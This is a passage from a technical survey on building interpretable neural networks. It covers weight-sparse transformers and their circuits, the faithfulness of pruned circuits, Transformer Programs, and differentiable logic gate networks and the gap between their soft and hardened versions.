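Codebooks and concept bottlenecks restrict what a layer can pass on. Another way to make a network readable is to leave its activations continuous but force most of its weights to be exactly zero, which removes those connections. In an ordinary language model, a unit may take input from thousands of others, so anyone tracing its activation has to consider thousands of weights. If only a handful of those weights are non-zero, a person can look at all of them.

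Having few connections should also discourage superposition, because overlapping features use more weights. In the earlier example of three features in two units, one feature used a single unit and the other two used both. Writing all three takes five non-zero weights, and reading them takes five more. If each feature has its own unit, writing takes three weights and reading takes three more. A network with plenty of units but few weights should therefore tend to give each feature its own unit.

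Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers they trained on Python code. (The version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports the same findings.) In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a block reads, computes or writes.

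### Training with most weights at zero

Each training step starts as usual, with a gradient and an update for every weight. The team then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping two weights in a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 changes them to 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0.

This hard choice causes less trouble than a hard threshold on an activation. The loss still changes smoothly around a weight of zero, so a zeroed weight can receive a useful gradient and become nonzero again. But it stays nonzero only if a single step makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weight. If the third weight moves from 0 to 0.05 while the second is still at −0.5, the third is set back to zero. Gao and colleagues think their method could explore different sets of weights more efficiently.

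The network starts out dense, and the number of non-zero weights falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models). The learning rate rises from a low value during the first 1% of training, called warm-up, and later decays. The team also divides it by the square root of the number of non-zero weights, because sparser networks need larger steps. With 1 weight in 1,000 left, this adjustment alone makes the learning rate about 32 times as large as it would be for the dense network. The team also clips the gradients, scaling down any whose typical size exceeds 1.

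The researchers tested these ingredients by changing one at a time. They found that clipping was essential for stable training. Warm-up was critical for stability at higher learning rates and substantially improved the best loss they could reach. Annealing helped the final model, but only when the learning rate rose as the weights disappeared.

The speed of annealing seems to matter less here than in Macfarlane and colleagues' program-writing model, whose fastest schedule ended at 0% accuracy. Gao and colleagues still find that slow annealing helps substantially, but some schedules that removed most weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. Similarly, a bug in their code made the biases and token embeddings go from dense to sparse quite suddenly midway through training, but fixing it made the models very slightly worse, so the team left it in. Perhaps fast annealing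 does less damage here because weights at zero still get gradients, so later training can correct early mistakes.

They also tried a method from 2018 that gives every weight a smooth, random gate, much as Gumbel-softmax does for a choice among options. It often switched off all the weights until the team limited its sparsity penalty, and even then its loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity. On this toy language task, then, a hard rule trained better than a smooth approximation.

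Barez and colleagues list training instability and scalability as the main limitations of weight-sparse training. The ablations suggest that clipping and warm-up control the instability at the sizes tested. Dead units are still a problem. The team tried to prevent them by keeping at least four non-zero weights in every unit, but this raised the loss, and they aren't sure they would do it again.

### Smaller circuits

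To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it has to choose ".add" or "+=" depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single place where a block reads from or writes to the running hidden state. The edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. Such a circuit is much more detailed than one made of whole attention heads.

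The search gives each node a switch and minimises

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs. The switches are hard, so the team used the slope of a sigmoid in the backward pass, a relative of the straight-through estimator. Nodes that are off stay frozen at their average activation over the training data, which researchers call mean ablation. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

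At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. In the reverse test, performance on the task collapsed when the researchers froze only the circuit.

Removing more weights from a network of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since there were more possible positions for those weights. More training data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger, so the most accurate version of a sparse model may not be the easiest to read.

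Sparse activations can also produce small circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made activations sparse instead of weights. In a small model trained on children's stories, the circuits they found for individual predictions had a median of 12 neurons.

### How the model closes a string

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark, but it must close with the same kind. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for Gao and colleagues to draw in full.

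The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds positively to either kind of opening mark. It detects that there is a quotation mark. A second neuron responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one, so it identifies the type.
2. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token, which raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

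To do this, an attention head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each earlier token, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the tokens' values. In this circuit, the key comes from the neuron that detects a mark, and the value comes from the neuron that identifies its type. Suppose that query times key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets 94% of the attention. The head outputs about 0.94 if the mark's value is +1, which leads the model to predict a double mark, and about −0.94 if the value is −1, which leads it to predict a single mark.

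The query hardly depends on the text. When the researchers replaced it with a constant across all the training data, the model's loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they set it to zero.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. With so few edges to check, the team is optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. But some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so their labels are reliable only for this task.

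A second circuit gives better evidence that the explanations are right, because its explanation predicts the model's mistakes. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and ends a list with two closing brackets instead of one if the average exceeds a threshold. The signal's strength therefore represents the depth of nesting. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close only one.

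Gao and colleagues found this error in the unpruned model. They could also make the model close two brackets on a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

These three circuits are favourable cases, because the team chose them for study by hand on the grounds that they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the team left out of the description add another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task.

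### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. The fastest circuits on a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to bring each one to the right place, so Gao and colleagues think sparse models can't match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

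A sparse network takes as much memory to train as a dense one of the same width, because the gradients and the optimiser's running averages cover all the weights, including those at zero. When the team kept only the most important running averages, training got noticeably worse. A long dense phase at the start would also take a lot of compute in a large model.

Gao and colleagues haven't been able to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Even in their existing models, particularly on harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. They suggest that much wider networks might fix this, or that a little superposition may be useful to a model. More capable models may also do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

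They therefore don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. One of the researchers writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team would like to build a series of readable models up to about the ability of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), find patterns in them, and look for the same patterns in larger models.

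### Bridges to a dense model

That plan only works if sparse and dense models do things in similar ways. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge between them before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which turns the dense model's hidden state $h_i^{d}$ into the sparse model's, $h_i^{s}$, and a decoder $g_i$, which goes the other way. One part of the loss rewards accurate translation:

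$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),h_i^{s}\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),h_i^{d}\big)$$

NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the target's size. Another part of the training covers mixed runs, which use blocks from both models. For example, the dense model might process the text up to its third block, after which a bridge translates the hidden state and the sparse model runs the remaining blocks. The sparse model can also go first. In either order, the result should match the dense model's own predictions. Testing every mixture of sparse and dense blocks would take too long, so the team trained only on runs that switch once.

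A sparse autoencoder only has to rebuild a hidden state, but here the sparse model also has to continue the computation from it. That is a stricter requirement, though a mixed run can still succeed even if the two models reach the same result in different ways.

The team then tested whether a change to one readable channel in the sparse model would have the expected effect in the dense one. They measured how much the channel's activation differs between two prompts, translated the difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's hidden state. They did this with two tasks on a four-layer dense model:

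- With a string that opened with a double mark, they shifted the channel for quotation type towards "single". The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply.
- With code ending in "return True", they shifted a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, as "while True" does. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

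Both results show that the sparse channel corresponds to a direction that matters in the dense model. They don't show that the dense model computes or uses that direction through the same steps. People would need to know that to read the sparse circuit as an explanation of the dense model. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary and suggest training bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception or refusals, where a sparse model wouldn't have to cover everything the dense one can do.

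Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each weight matrix of a finished dense model by the product of two sparse ones:

$$W\approx AB$$

Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can switch each one off separately. When the team replaced a single matrix, their method preserved the model's predictions as well as a transcoder did, with less than 1% of the data. It also typically needed fewer connections to explain a task. They tested this on models with up to 27 billion weights. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, after some further training of the non-zero values.

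This takes far less compute than training a sparse model from scratch. But the new units read from and write to the dense model's channels, which may still be polysemantic, so a short list of connections could be just as hard to understand as a long one.

### Do the circuits show what the model does?

Mean ablation is a fairly weak test of whether a circuit is faithful. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It requires values that are equivalent under the explanation to be interchangeable. For example, if a neuron is supposed to signal only "double quotation mark", its value on one string with a double mark should work equally well on any other such string. Causal scrubbing also requires that any node that is irrelevant under the explanation be replaceable by its value on any other input.

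Suppose a node outside the circuit is −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the rest. Mean ablation holds it at 0, while causal scrubbing would set it to −1 on some runs and +1 on others. If the circuit gives the right answer only when the node is near 0, causal scrubbing will reveal the problem but mean ablation won't.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits meet the first requirement on only some tasks, and that the second was much harder to meet than mean ablation in early experiments. They defend mean ablation, the weaker test, by arguing that freezing nodes at unusual values should harm performance much more often than it helps, which would make circuits look worse than they are.

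That argument is unconvincing because the pruning method searches for the set of nodes that gives the lowest loss, rather than choosing which nodes to freeze at random, so it can find the rare combinations that help. One reader made a similar point in the comments on Drori (2026), *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, the most detailed criticism so far. In a large network, a search can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out, and the few that remain will seem to explain everything.

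Drori trained new sparse models on simple English stories and largely reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

The circuits also looked readable, but they appeared unfaithful in several tests. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for men's names and "when" for women's, a rule that the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so a circuit's size is some evidence of whether it is real. But since pruning can find a small circuit for a skill the model doesn't have, finding one doesn't prove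 that the model uses it.

Comparing the pruned and complete models also showed that some components behaved differently in the two. Someone who studied only the pruned model would have misdescribed what those components do in the complete one. An attention head that focused on the name in the complete model spread its attention evenly after pruning. One node responded to men's names in the complete model and to women's names in the pruned one.

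The clearest failure came from sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because it refers to Leo. Drori pruned only on sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second, but the two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of their circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences. This is a good example of Barez and colleagues' warning that searching for circuits by gradient descent is sensitive to random starts.

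Not all of this applies equally to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori froze removed nodes at zero rather than at their averages because this usually gave much smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Unlike the English circuits, the bracket circuit has also correctly predicted new mistakes in the complete model. But nobody has yet shown that sparse models still have much smaller circuits under a stricter test.

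### Explaining single weights

Researchers can avoid the pruning problem by changing one weight at a time in the complete model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) to find out when a weight matters across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

The researchers set one non-zero weight in an MLP block to zero and recorded where the model's next-token probabilities changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what those places had in common. One function returned true when the current token was "import" or "from".

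To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true, and measured how much of the damage this undid. They call this recovery. They then restored the weight only where the function was false, which gives the inverse. A good function has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so its score is

$$\text{score}=\min(\text{recovery},\;1-\text{inverse})$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function is true leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it where the function is false leaves a rise of 0.00095, the inverse is 0.05, and the score is 0.9. To count as an explanation, a function had to score at least 0.75 and be true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes functions that are true nearly everywhere, because restoring the weight at those positions would undo the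 damage without explaining anything.

The researchers then tested the best function for each weight on text that the language model had never seen. In the strictest version, the average score over ten new samples had to pass reliably. They compared Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model by Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text:

| Model | Explained on the original text | Explained on new text | Explained reliably on ten new samples |
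|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training data. By the strictest measure, the sparse one has about six times the share of explained weights. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. (The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column of these results.)

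The four models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the functions, but the percentages varied by up to about 30 points, so they are better for comparing models than as absolute figures. Between 85% and 90% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable explanation. About 98–99% of all the weights in these models are zero, which is the main reason Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim can also state that the great majority of the weights have explanations.

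Some of the explanations were more specific than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model responded mainly to numbers, and a person would probably have labeled it a digit detector. Some of its nine input weights were for one-digit numbers, and others were for numbers with two or three digits.

Each function describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight does there. Most functions used only the current token or its neighbours, and none tracked anything across a passage, such as whether a string was still open. This method would miss a weight whose role depends on such context, so the true share of explainable weights could be higher.

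## Train with soft choices and run with hard ones

People need a network's choices to be discrete only when they read the finished network. During training, the network could make the soft choices that gradient descent needs, such as 60% of one option and 40% of another, and then switch to the most likely option in each case at the end. Gao and colleagues' transformers do something similar with their weights, which start dense and end sparse.

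If the switch from soft to hard choices works, people use the hard network, so a correct list of its choices describes the whole computation. Training is also easier than with hard choices throughout, because backpropagation gives correct gradients for the soft network.

But those gradients improve only the soft network, and the hard one may behave differently. Training may also settle on a poor set of choices, or on so many that nobody can follow the result.

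### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, tried this with transformers small enough to turn into Python code. They started from RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr already turned RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues wanted to go the other way and get a program out of a trained network. An ordinary transformer has no simple counterpart in code, so they restricted the network:

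1. Every variable has its own slot. Instead of adding its output to a shared hidden state, each attention head writes it to a new slot that no other part can change. A variable with eight possible values has a slot of eight numbers, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others.
2. Each head reads one slot for its query, one for its key and one for its value. It learns which slots to read.
3. Each head picks one position in the text. A learned table gives one matching key value for every query value. The head goes to the nearest position with that key value and copies what it finds in the value slot. If nothing matches, it goes to the first token.
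4. Each MLP block is a lookup table. It reads two variables and outputs a new one, so with eight values per variable, a table of 64 entries describes it completely.

Some heads count the matching positions instead of copying from one of them, which helps with tasks that involve counting.

During training, the choices of slot, match and position are all soft. The network learns a probability for each option and samples using Gumbel-softmax, with a temperature that falls from 3 to 0.01. At the end, the researchers harden the network by keeping only the most probable option for each choice, then convert it to a Python program that behaves identically, with each head written as a list of "if" statements.

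In one simple task, the network reads alternating letters and numbers and has to recall which number followed the last letter when it appeared earlier. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The learned program needs two heads. At each position, the first head stores a copy of the previous token, so the position with "1" also stores "a". At the final "a", the second head finds the position where the first one stored "a" and copies the "1" from there. The program got every test example right.

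### What training finds and what it misses

The researchers then trained programs for seven harder tasks. Sequences had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. The accuracies are per token, and the code lengths are for the same programs after redundant lines were automatically removed.

| Task | Example | Accuracy | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | abbc → cbba | 99.8% | 713 |
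| Count each token's occurrences | abbc → 1221 | 100% | 160 |
| Count the distinct tokens that are equally common | abbc → 2112 | 98.4% | 423 |
| Sort | cbab → abbc | 99.8% | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | abbc → bac | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check brackets of one kind |()) → valid until the last bracket | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two kinds | ({ }) → valid | 99.1% | 733 |

Most of these results are good, but the tasks are tiny. When the researchers doubled the maximum length and the vocabulary of the string tasks to 16, accuracy fell, and in the hardest setting the programs scored over 50 points lower than ordinary transformers. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, but not on those that involve counting occurrences.

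The programs did better on some language tasks. One task was to label the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. A Transformer Program scored 76.1 on F1, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. On three of four text classification tasks, the programs came within a point of ordinary transformers or beat them. But a model that ignores word order came within about a point of the programs on the same three tasks, so these results are weak evidence that the programs can handle language. The ordinary transformers were also small and started with only existing word vectors.

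Friedman and colleagues admit that training often misses a perfect program that a person can write. For example, this program reverses a string of any length:

1. A head finds the end marker and copies its position to every token.
2. An MLP block subtracts each token's own position from that number.
3. A second head goes to the resulting position and copies the token there.

In "abbc", the letters are at positions 1 to 4 and the end marker is at 5. Position 1 therefore gets the letter at position 5 − 1 = 4, which is "c", and position 4 gets the letter at position 5 − 4 = 1, which is "a". This method needs two layers with one head each. The best program that training found for strings of up to 8 tokens had three layers with eight heads each.

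To find where training goes wrong, the researchers set parts of this solution by hand, then trained a two-layer network on strings of up to 16 tokens. The network always had to learn the subtraction and the final output weights.

| Choices set by hand | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 23%, 24%, 24% |
| All of them | 99.9%, 99.9%, 81% |
| All except which slots the MLP block reads | 95%, 94%, 95% |
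| All except the first head's matching table | 99%, 84%, 78% |
| All except which slots the first head reads | 36%, 44%, 42% |
| All except the second head's matching table | 38%, 40%, 19% |
| All except which slots the second head reads | 17%, 14%, 20% |

The network can run the perfect program, so it doesn't fail on this task for lack of capacity. The attention heads are the difficult part. Friedman and colleagues write that training fails if even one attention component starts out random, which slightly overstates the result for the first head's matching table. A head that reads the wrong slot probably gives the rest of the network no useful information, so no small change to the other parts lowers the loss.

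In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) skip training and compile hand-written symbolic programs exactly into a transformer with discrete attention. Such networks can therefore have readable solutions, whether or not gradient descent can produce them.

### Formulas in place of lookup tables

Variables with only a few possible values are poorly suited to arithmetic. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, the Discrete Transformer, whose variables are ordinary numbers. The discrete choices are which variables each part reads and which position each head copies from. Very small MLPs, usually with two inputs, do the arithmetic. The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training.

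Afterwards, the team checks whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy the number one step back" or "copy the largest of the last few numbers". For each small MLP, it uses symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits the data. In one task, the network had to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. The raw code for this is full of unhelpful constants such as 3.57 and −0.61, but it simplifies to

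$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

With two 1s, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as it should.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for an earlier method that works on recurrent networks. They also handled five tasks with continuous values, which the earlier method can't do. The failures include 67% accuracy on "div_3" and 2% on a physics task called "magnetic". The team left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the method would do on problems that have no short formula.

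Zhang and colleagues also tracked the gap between the hard and soft losses during training. On the five tasks they plotted, training with soft choices went as intended. The soft loss fell first, and the gap closed slightly later, as the temperature dropped and the network's choices became final. Networks with more parts than the task needed were less stable. Slower annealing helped, which fits Macfarlane and colleagues' results on annealing too quickly.

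Each formula only approximates an MLP, so a little of the translation problem remains. But a function of two numbers is much easier to approximate than a whole hidden state, and the errors were tiny on most tasks. The architecture also affects which program the network learns. With the MLPs removed, the network used attention instead of arithmetic to find the larger of two numbers.

### Networks of logic gates

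Differentiable logic gate networks, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, go further by making every unit a single logic gate. A gate takes two inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and outputs 0 or 1. There are four possible input pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 different gates. They include AND (on if both inputs are on), OR (on if at least one is) and XOR (on if exactly one is).

In the basic design, each unit gets its inputs from two random units in the layer below, and these connections never change. Training only has to choose a gate for each unit. During training, the unit outputs a mixture of all 16:

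$$f(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{16} q_i\,h_i(a,b),\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $h_i$ is a gate, $q_i$ is its weight in the mixture, and the $z_i$ are the numbers the unit learns. The inputs $a$ and $b$ can now lie between 0 and 1, so every gate needs a smooth version. AND becomes $ab$, OR becomes $a+b-ab$, and XOR becomes $a+b-2ab$. If both inputs are 0.6, these give 0.36, 0.84 and 0.48.

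After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. An image classifier splits the last layer's gates into one group per class and chooses the class whose group has the most gates on. Digital chips are built from such gates, so they can run the finished network very efficiently, which is the main reason for the design.

### The discretisation gap

The discretisation gap is the performance a model loses when its soft choices become hard. Even a single unit can produce this gap, for example if it finishes training with a weight of 0.40 on AND, 0.35 on XOR and 0.25 on OR.

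| Inputs | Soft output | Soft output with a cut at 0.5 | AND alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

When its output is thresholded at 0.5, the soft unit computes OR, because XOR and OR together outweigh AND when one input is on, and AND and OR together outweigh XOR when both are on. Hardening keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which is AND, and this gives the wrong output for two of the four inputs. OR would have been right on all four, even though it has the smallest weight of the three.

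The problem is worse in a deep network because it doesn't apply a cut between layers during training. A unit that learned to work with an input of 0.6 gets 0 when the choices are made hard, so its own output may change too, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

### Making hard choices during training

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that hardening can lower the accuracy of ordinary logic gate networks by about 3%. They tested a remedy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, using networks with 12 layers of 256,000 gates each.

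To fix this, they randomly sample a single gate for each unit in every training pass, according to the weights, using Jang and colleagues' hybrid of Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator. The network therefore uses hard choices from the start, although the choice for each unit can still change during training.

This reduced the discretisation gap by 98%. In ordinary networks the gap grew with depth and took longer to shrink, but with the new method it stayed small at every depth tested. The new method needed 4.75 times fewer training steps to match the ordinary network's best accuracy after hardening. Each step took about 5% longer, so training was about 4.5 times as fast overall. The ordinary network was still improving when its 48 hours of training ended, so the two networks might end up closer in accuracy with more time.

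Much of the gap seems to come from gates that did not settle on one choice during training. Nearly 50% of the gates in the ordinary network, mostly in the early layers, still had weights about as spread out as before training, while the new method left no gates in that state.

Yousefi and colleagues also tested the Gumbel noise without the hard choices. The noise alone reduced the gap and sped up training. Adding the hard choices reduced the gap further but slowed training slightly.

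The temperature stayed fixed during each run and affected training speed more than final accuracy. Final accuracy was 56–58% for every temperature from 0.05 to 1, and fell to 48% at 2. At 0.25, the network needed 440,000 steps to get within 1% of its best accuracy, compared with 918,000 at a temperature of 1.

The researchers explain the smaller gap by showing that the noise approximately adds a penalty to the loss:

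$$J \approx L+\frac{\pi^2}{12\,\tau^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The term $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ measures how sharply the loss curves around the current gate scores. If the loss is flat there, moving from a mixture to a single gate should change the loss less. This is plausible, and the estimated curvature fell with the temperature. But the approximation leaves out terms that grow like $1/\tau^3$, so it is reliable only at high temperatures, and the method worked best at low ones.

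### Choosing when to fix each gate

A small gap doesn't guarantee a good network, because a poor soft network can harden into an equally poor one. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) therefore compares the hardened network with the best possible network of gates.

He proves that even very confident units can harden into the wrong gates. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and outputs the number that are on, and the right answer is always 5. Each unit could put a weight of 0.995 on the gate "always 0" and 0.005 on "always 1". The soft outputs then add up to exactly 5, which is correct. But every unit's heaviest gate is "always 0", so the hardened network outputs 0. Setting any five units to "always 1" and the rest to "always 0" would have given the right answer. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

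An obvious alternative is to choose each gate by its effect on the task. Measuring this for all 16 options in every unit would take far too many runs, so Gerlach estimates it from the gradients that training computes anyway:

$$S(k)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\,(a_k-a)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $a$ is the unit's soft output and $a_k$ is its output with gate $k$ alone. A negative score predicts that switching to gate $k$ will lower the loss.

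In the earlier example, suppose that the right answers are those of OR, that all four inputs are equally common, and that the loss is the squared error. The soft output for (0, 1) is 0.6 where it should be 1, so the slope is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8. AND would change the output by −0.6, for a predicted change in the loss of +0.48 on that input. Averaging over all four inputs gives:

| Gate | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
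|---|---|---|
| AND | +0.18 | +0.39 |
| XOR | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| OR | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Always 1 | −0.22 | +0.14 |

By this score, AND is correctly a bad choice, but XOR is wrongly a good one, and "always 1" is as good as OR. The soft output for (0, 0) is already exactly right, so the slope there is zero and the estimate doesn't include the error that "always 1" would cause. Slopes only describe the effect of small changes, and replacing 0 with 1 is a large change.

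Gerlach found the same problem in practice. He trained convolutional versions of these networks on CIFAR-10, fixed single gates and measured how the loss changed. Depending on the layer and the architecture, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from −0.63 to 0.45 when he chose the gate with the best score, and from 0.58 to 0.99 when he kept the heaviest gate. Keeping the heaviest gate usually changed the unit's output very little, so the slope predicted the effect on the loss well. Choosing the gate with the best score changed the output far more. Allowing only small changes didn't help, since the apparent advantage disappeared on data not used to choose the gates.

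He therefore uses the score only to decide when to fix a gate. Once a unit's score has stayed negative for several checks in a row, he permanently fixes the unit to its heaviest gate, always using that same rule to choose. The other units keep training and can adapt. He compared this with fixing all the gates at once partway through training and with the usual hardening at the end. The figures are test accuracies after hardening, for two architectures in two sizes.

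| When the gates become hard | Compact, small | Compact, medium | TreeLogicNet, small | TreeLogicNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, using the score | 66.3% | 69.3% | 60.8% | 71.3% |
| All at once, partway through | 66.4% | 69.3% | 60.5% | 71.2% |
| Only at the end | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 70.5% |

Switching to hard gates before training ends improves results by 1 to 2 points in most cases, but the careful schedule does no better than fixing all the gates at once. Gerlach concludes that the benefit comes largely from letting the network adapt to hard gates while it is still training. Fixing each gate when its own weights had settled did worse than either method in all four columns.

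With Yousefi and colleagues' method, the example unit would act as a pure AND gate in about 40% of training passes. Its errors in those passes would shift weight to other gates, and the unit could keep switching until training ended. With Gerlach's method, the unit would stay soft for now because the score for AND is positive, and would later settle permanently on one gate. Both methods choose the gate with the most weight in the end, so neither directly searches for a better combination of gates. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 aren't comparable because the architectures differ.

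### Can anyone read the hardened network?

Closing the gap makes the hard network accurate, but not necessarily readable. Yousefi and colleagues' standard network has 12 × 256,000 gates, or about 3.1 million. Each gate is trivial to understand on its own, but inspecting every one for a second would take about five weeks without a break and wouldn't reveal what role any of them plays in the network.

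Looking at one output at a time hardly helps. A gate in the last layer depends on two gates in the layer below, which depend on four in the layer below that. Tracing one gate back through 12 layers can involve as many as 4,095 gates, and each class has about 25,600 gates in the last layer. Gao and colleagues hoped that units with few connections would be easier to read. These networks are discrete and their gates have only two inputs each, but they are still hard to read. This is partly because the wiring is random, so there is no reason to expect a gate to match anything a person would recognise.

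Transformer Programs are easier to follow because their variables have names and programmers can step through the code with an ordinary debugger. But the code is often a collection of shortcuts. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and to a 4 from later positions. If it finds a 4, the program becomes more likely to output 4 at positions three to six. Many rules like this together reach over 99% accuracy on short sequences, but the program contains no general method for sorting.

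Discrete values can also be as hard to name as dense ones. The program that labels names in news articles sorts words into learned groups, and a word from one of these groups makes the program more likely to label the next word as a place. The group contains "at" and "In", which makes sense, but also "Saturday" and "match". Friedman and colleagues accept that their programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and suggest reading the larger ones as collections of separate rules.

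Hard choices may not be necessary to get a short program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small ordinary transformers and extracted programs from them afterwards. They rewrote each network as a program in a version of RASP that allows soft attention. They then removed every part that had little effect on the output and replaced the remaining matrices with simple standard operations where they could. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3. The short program counts each character and outputs the most common one.

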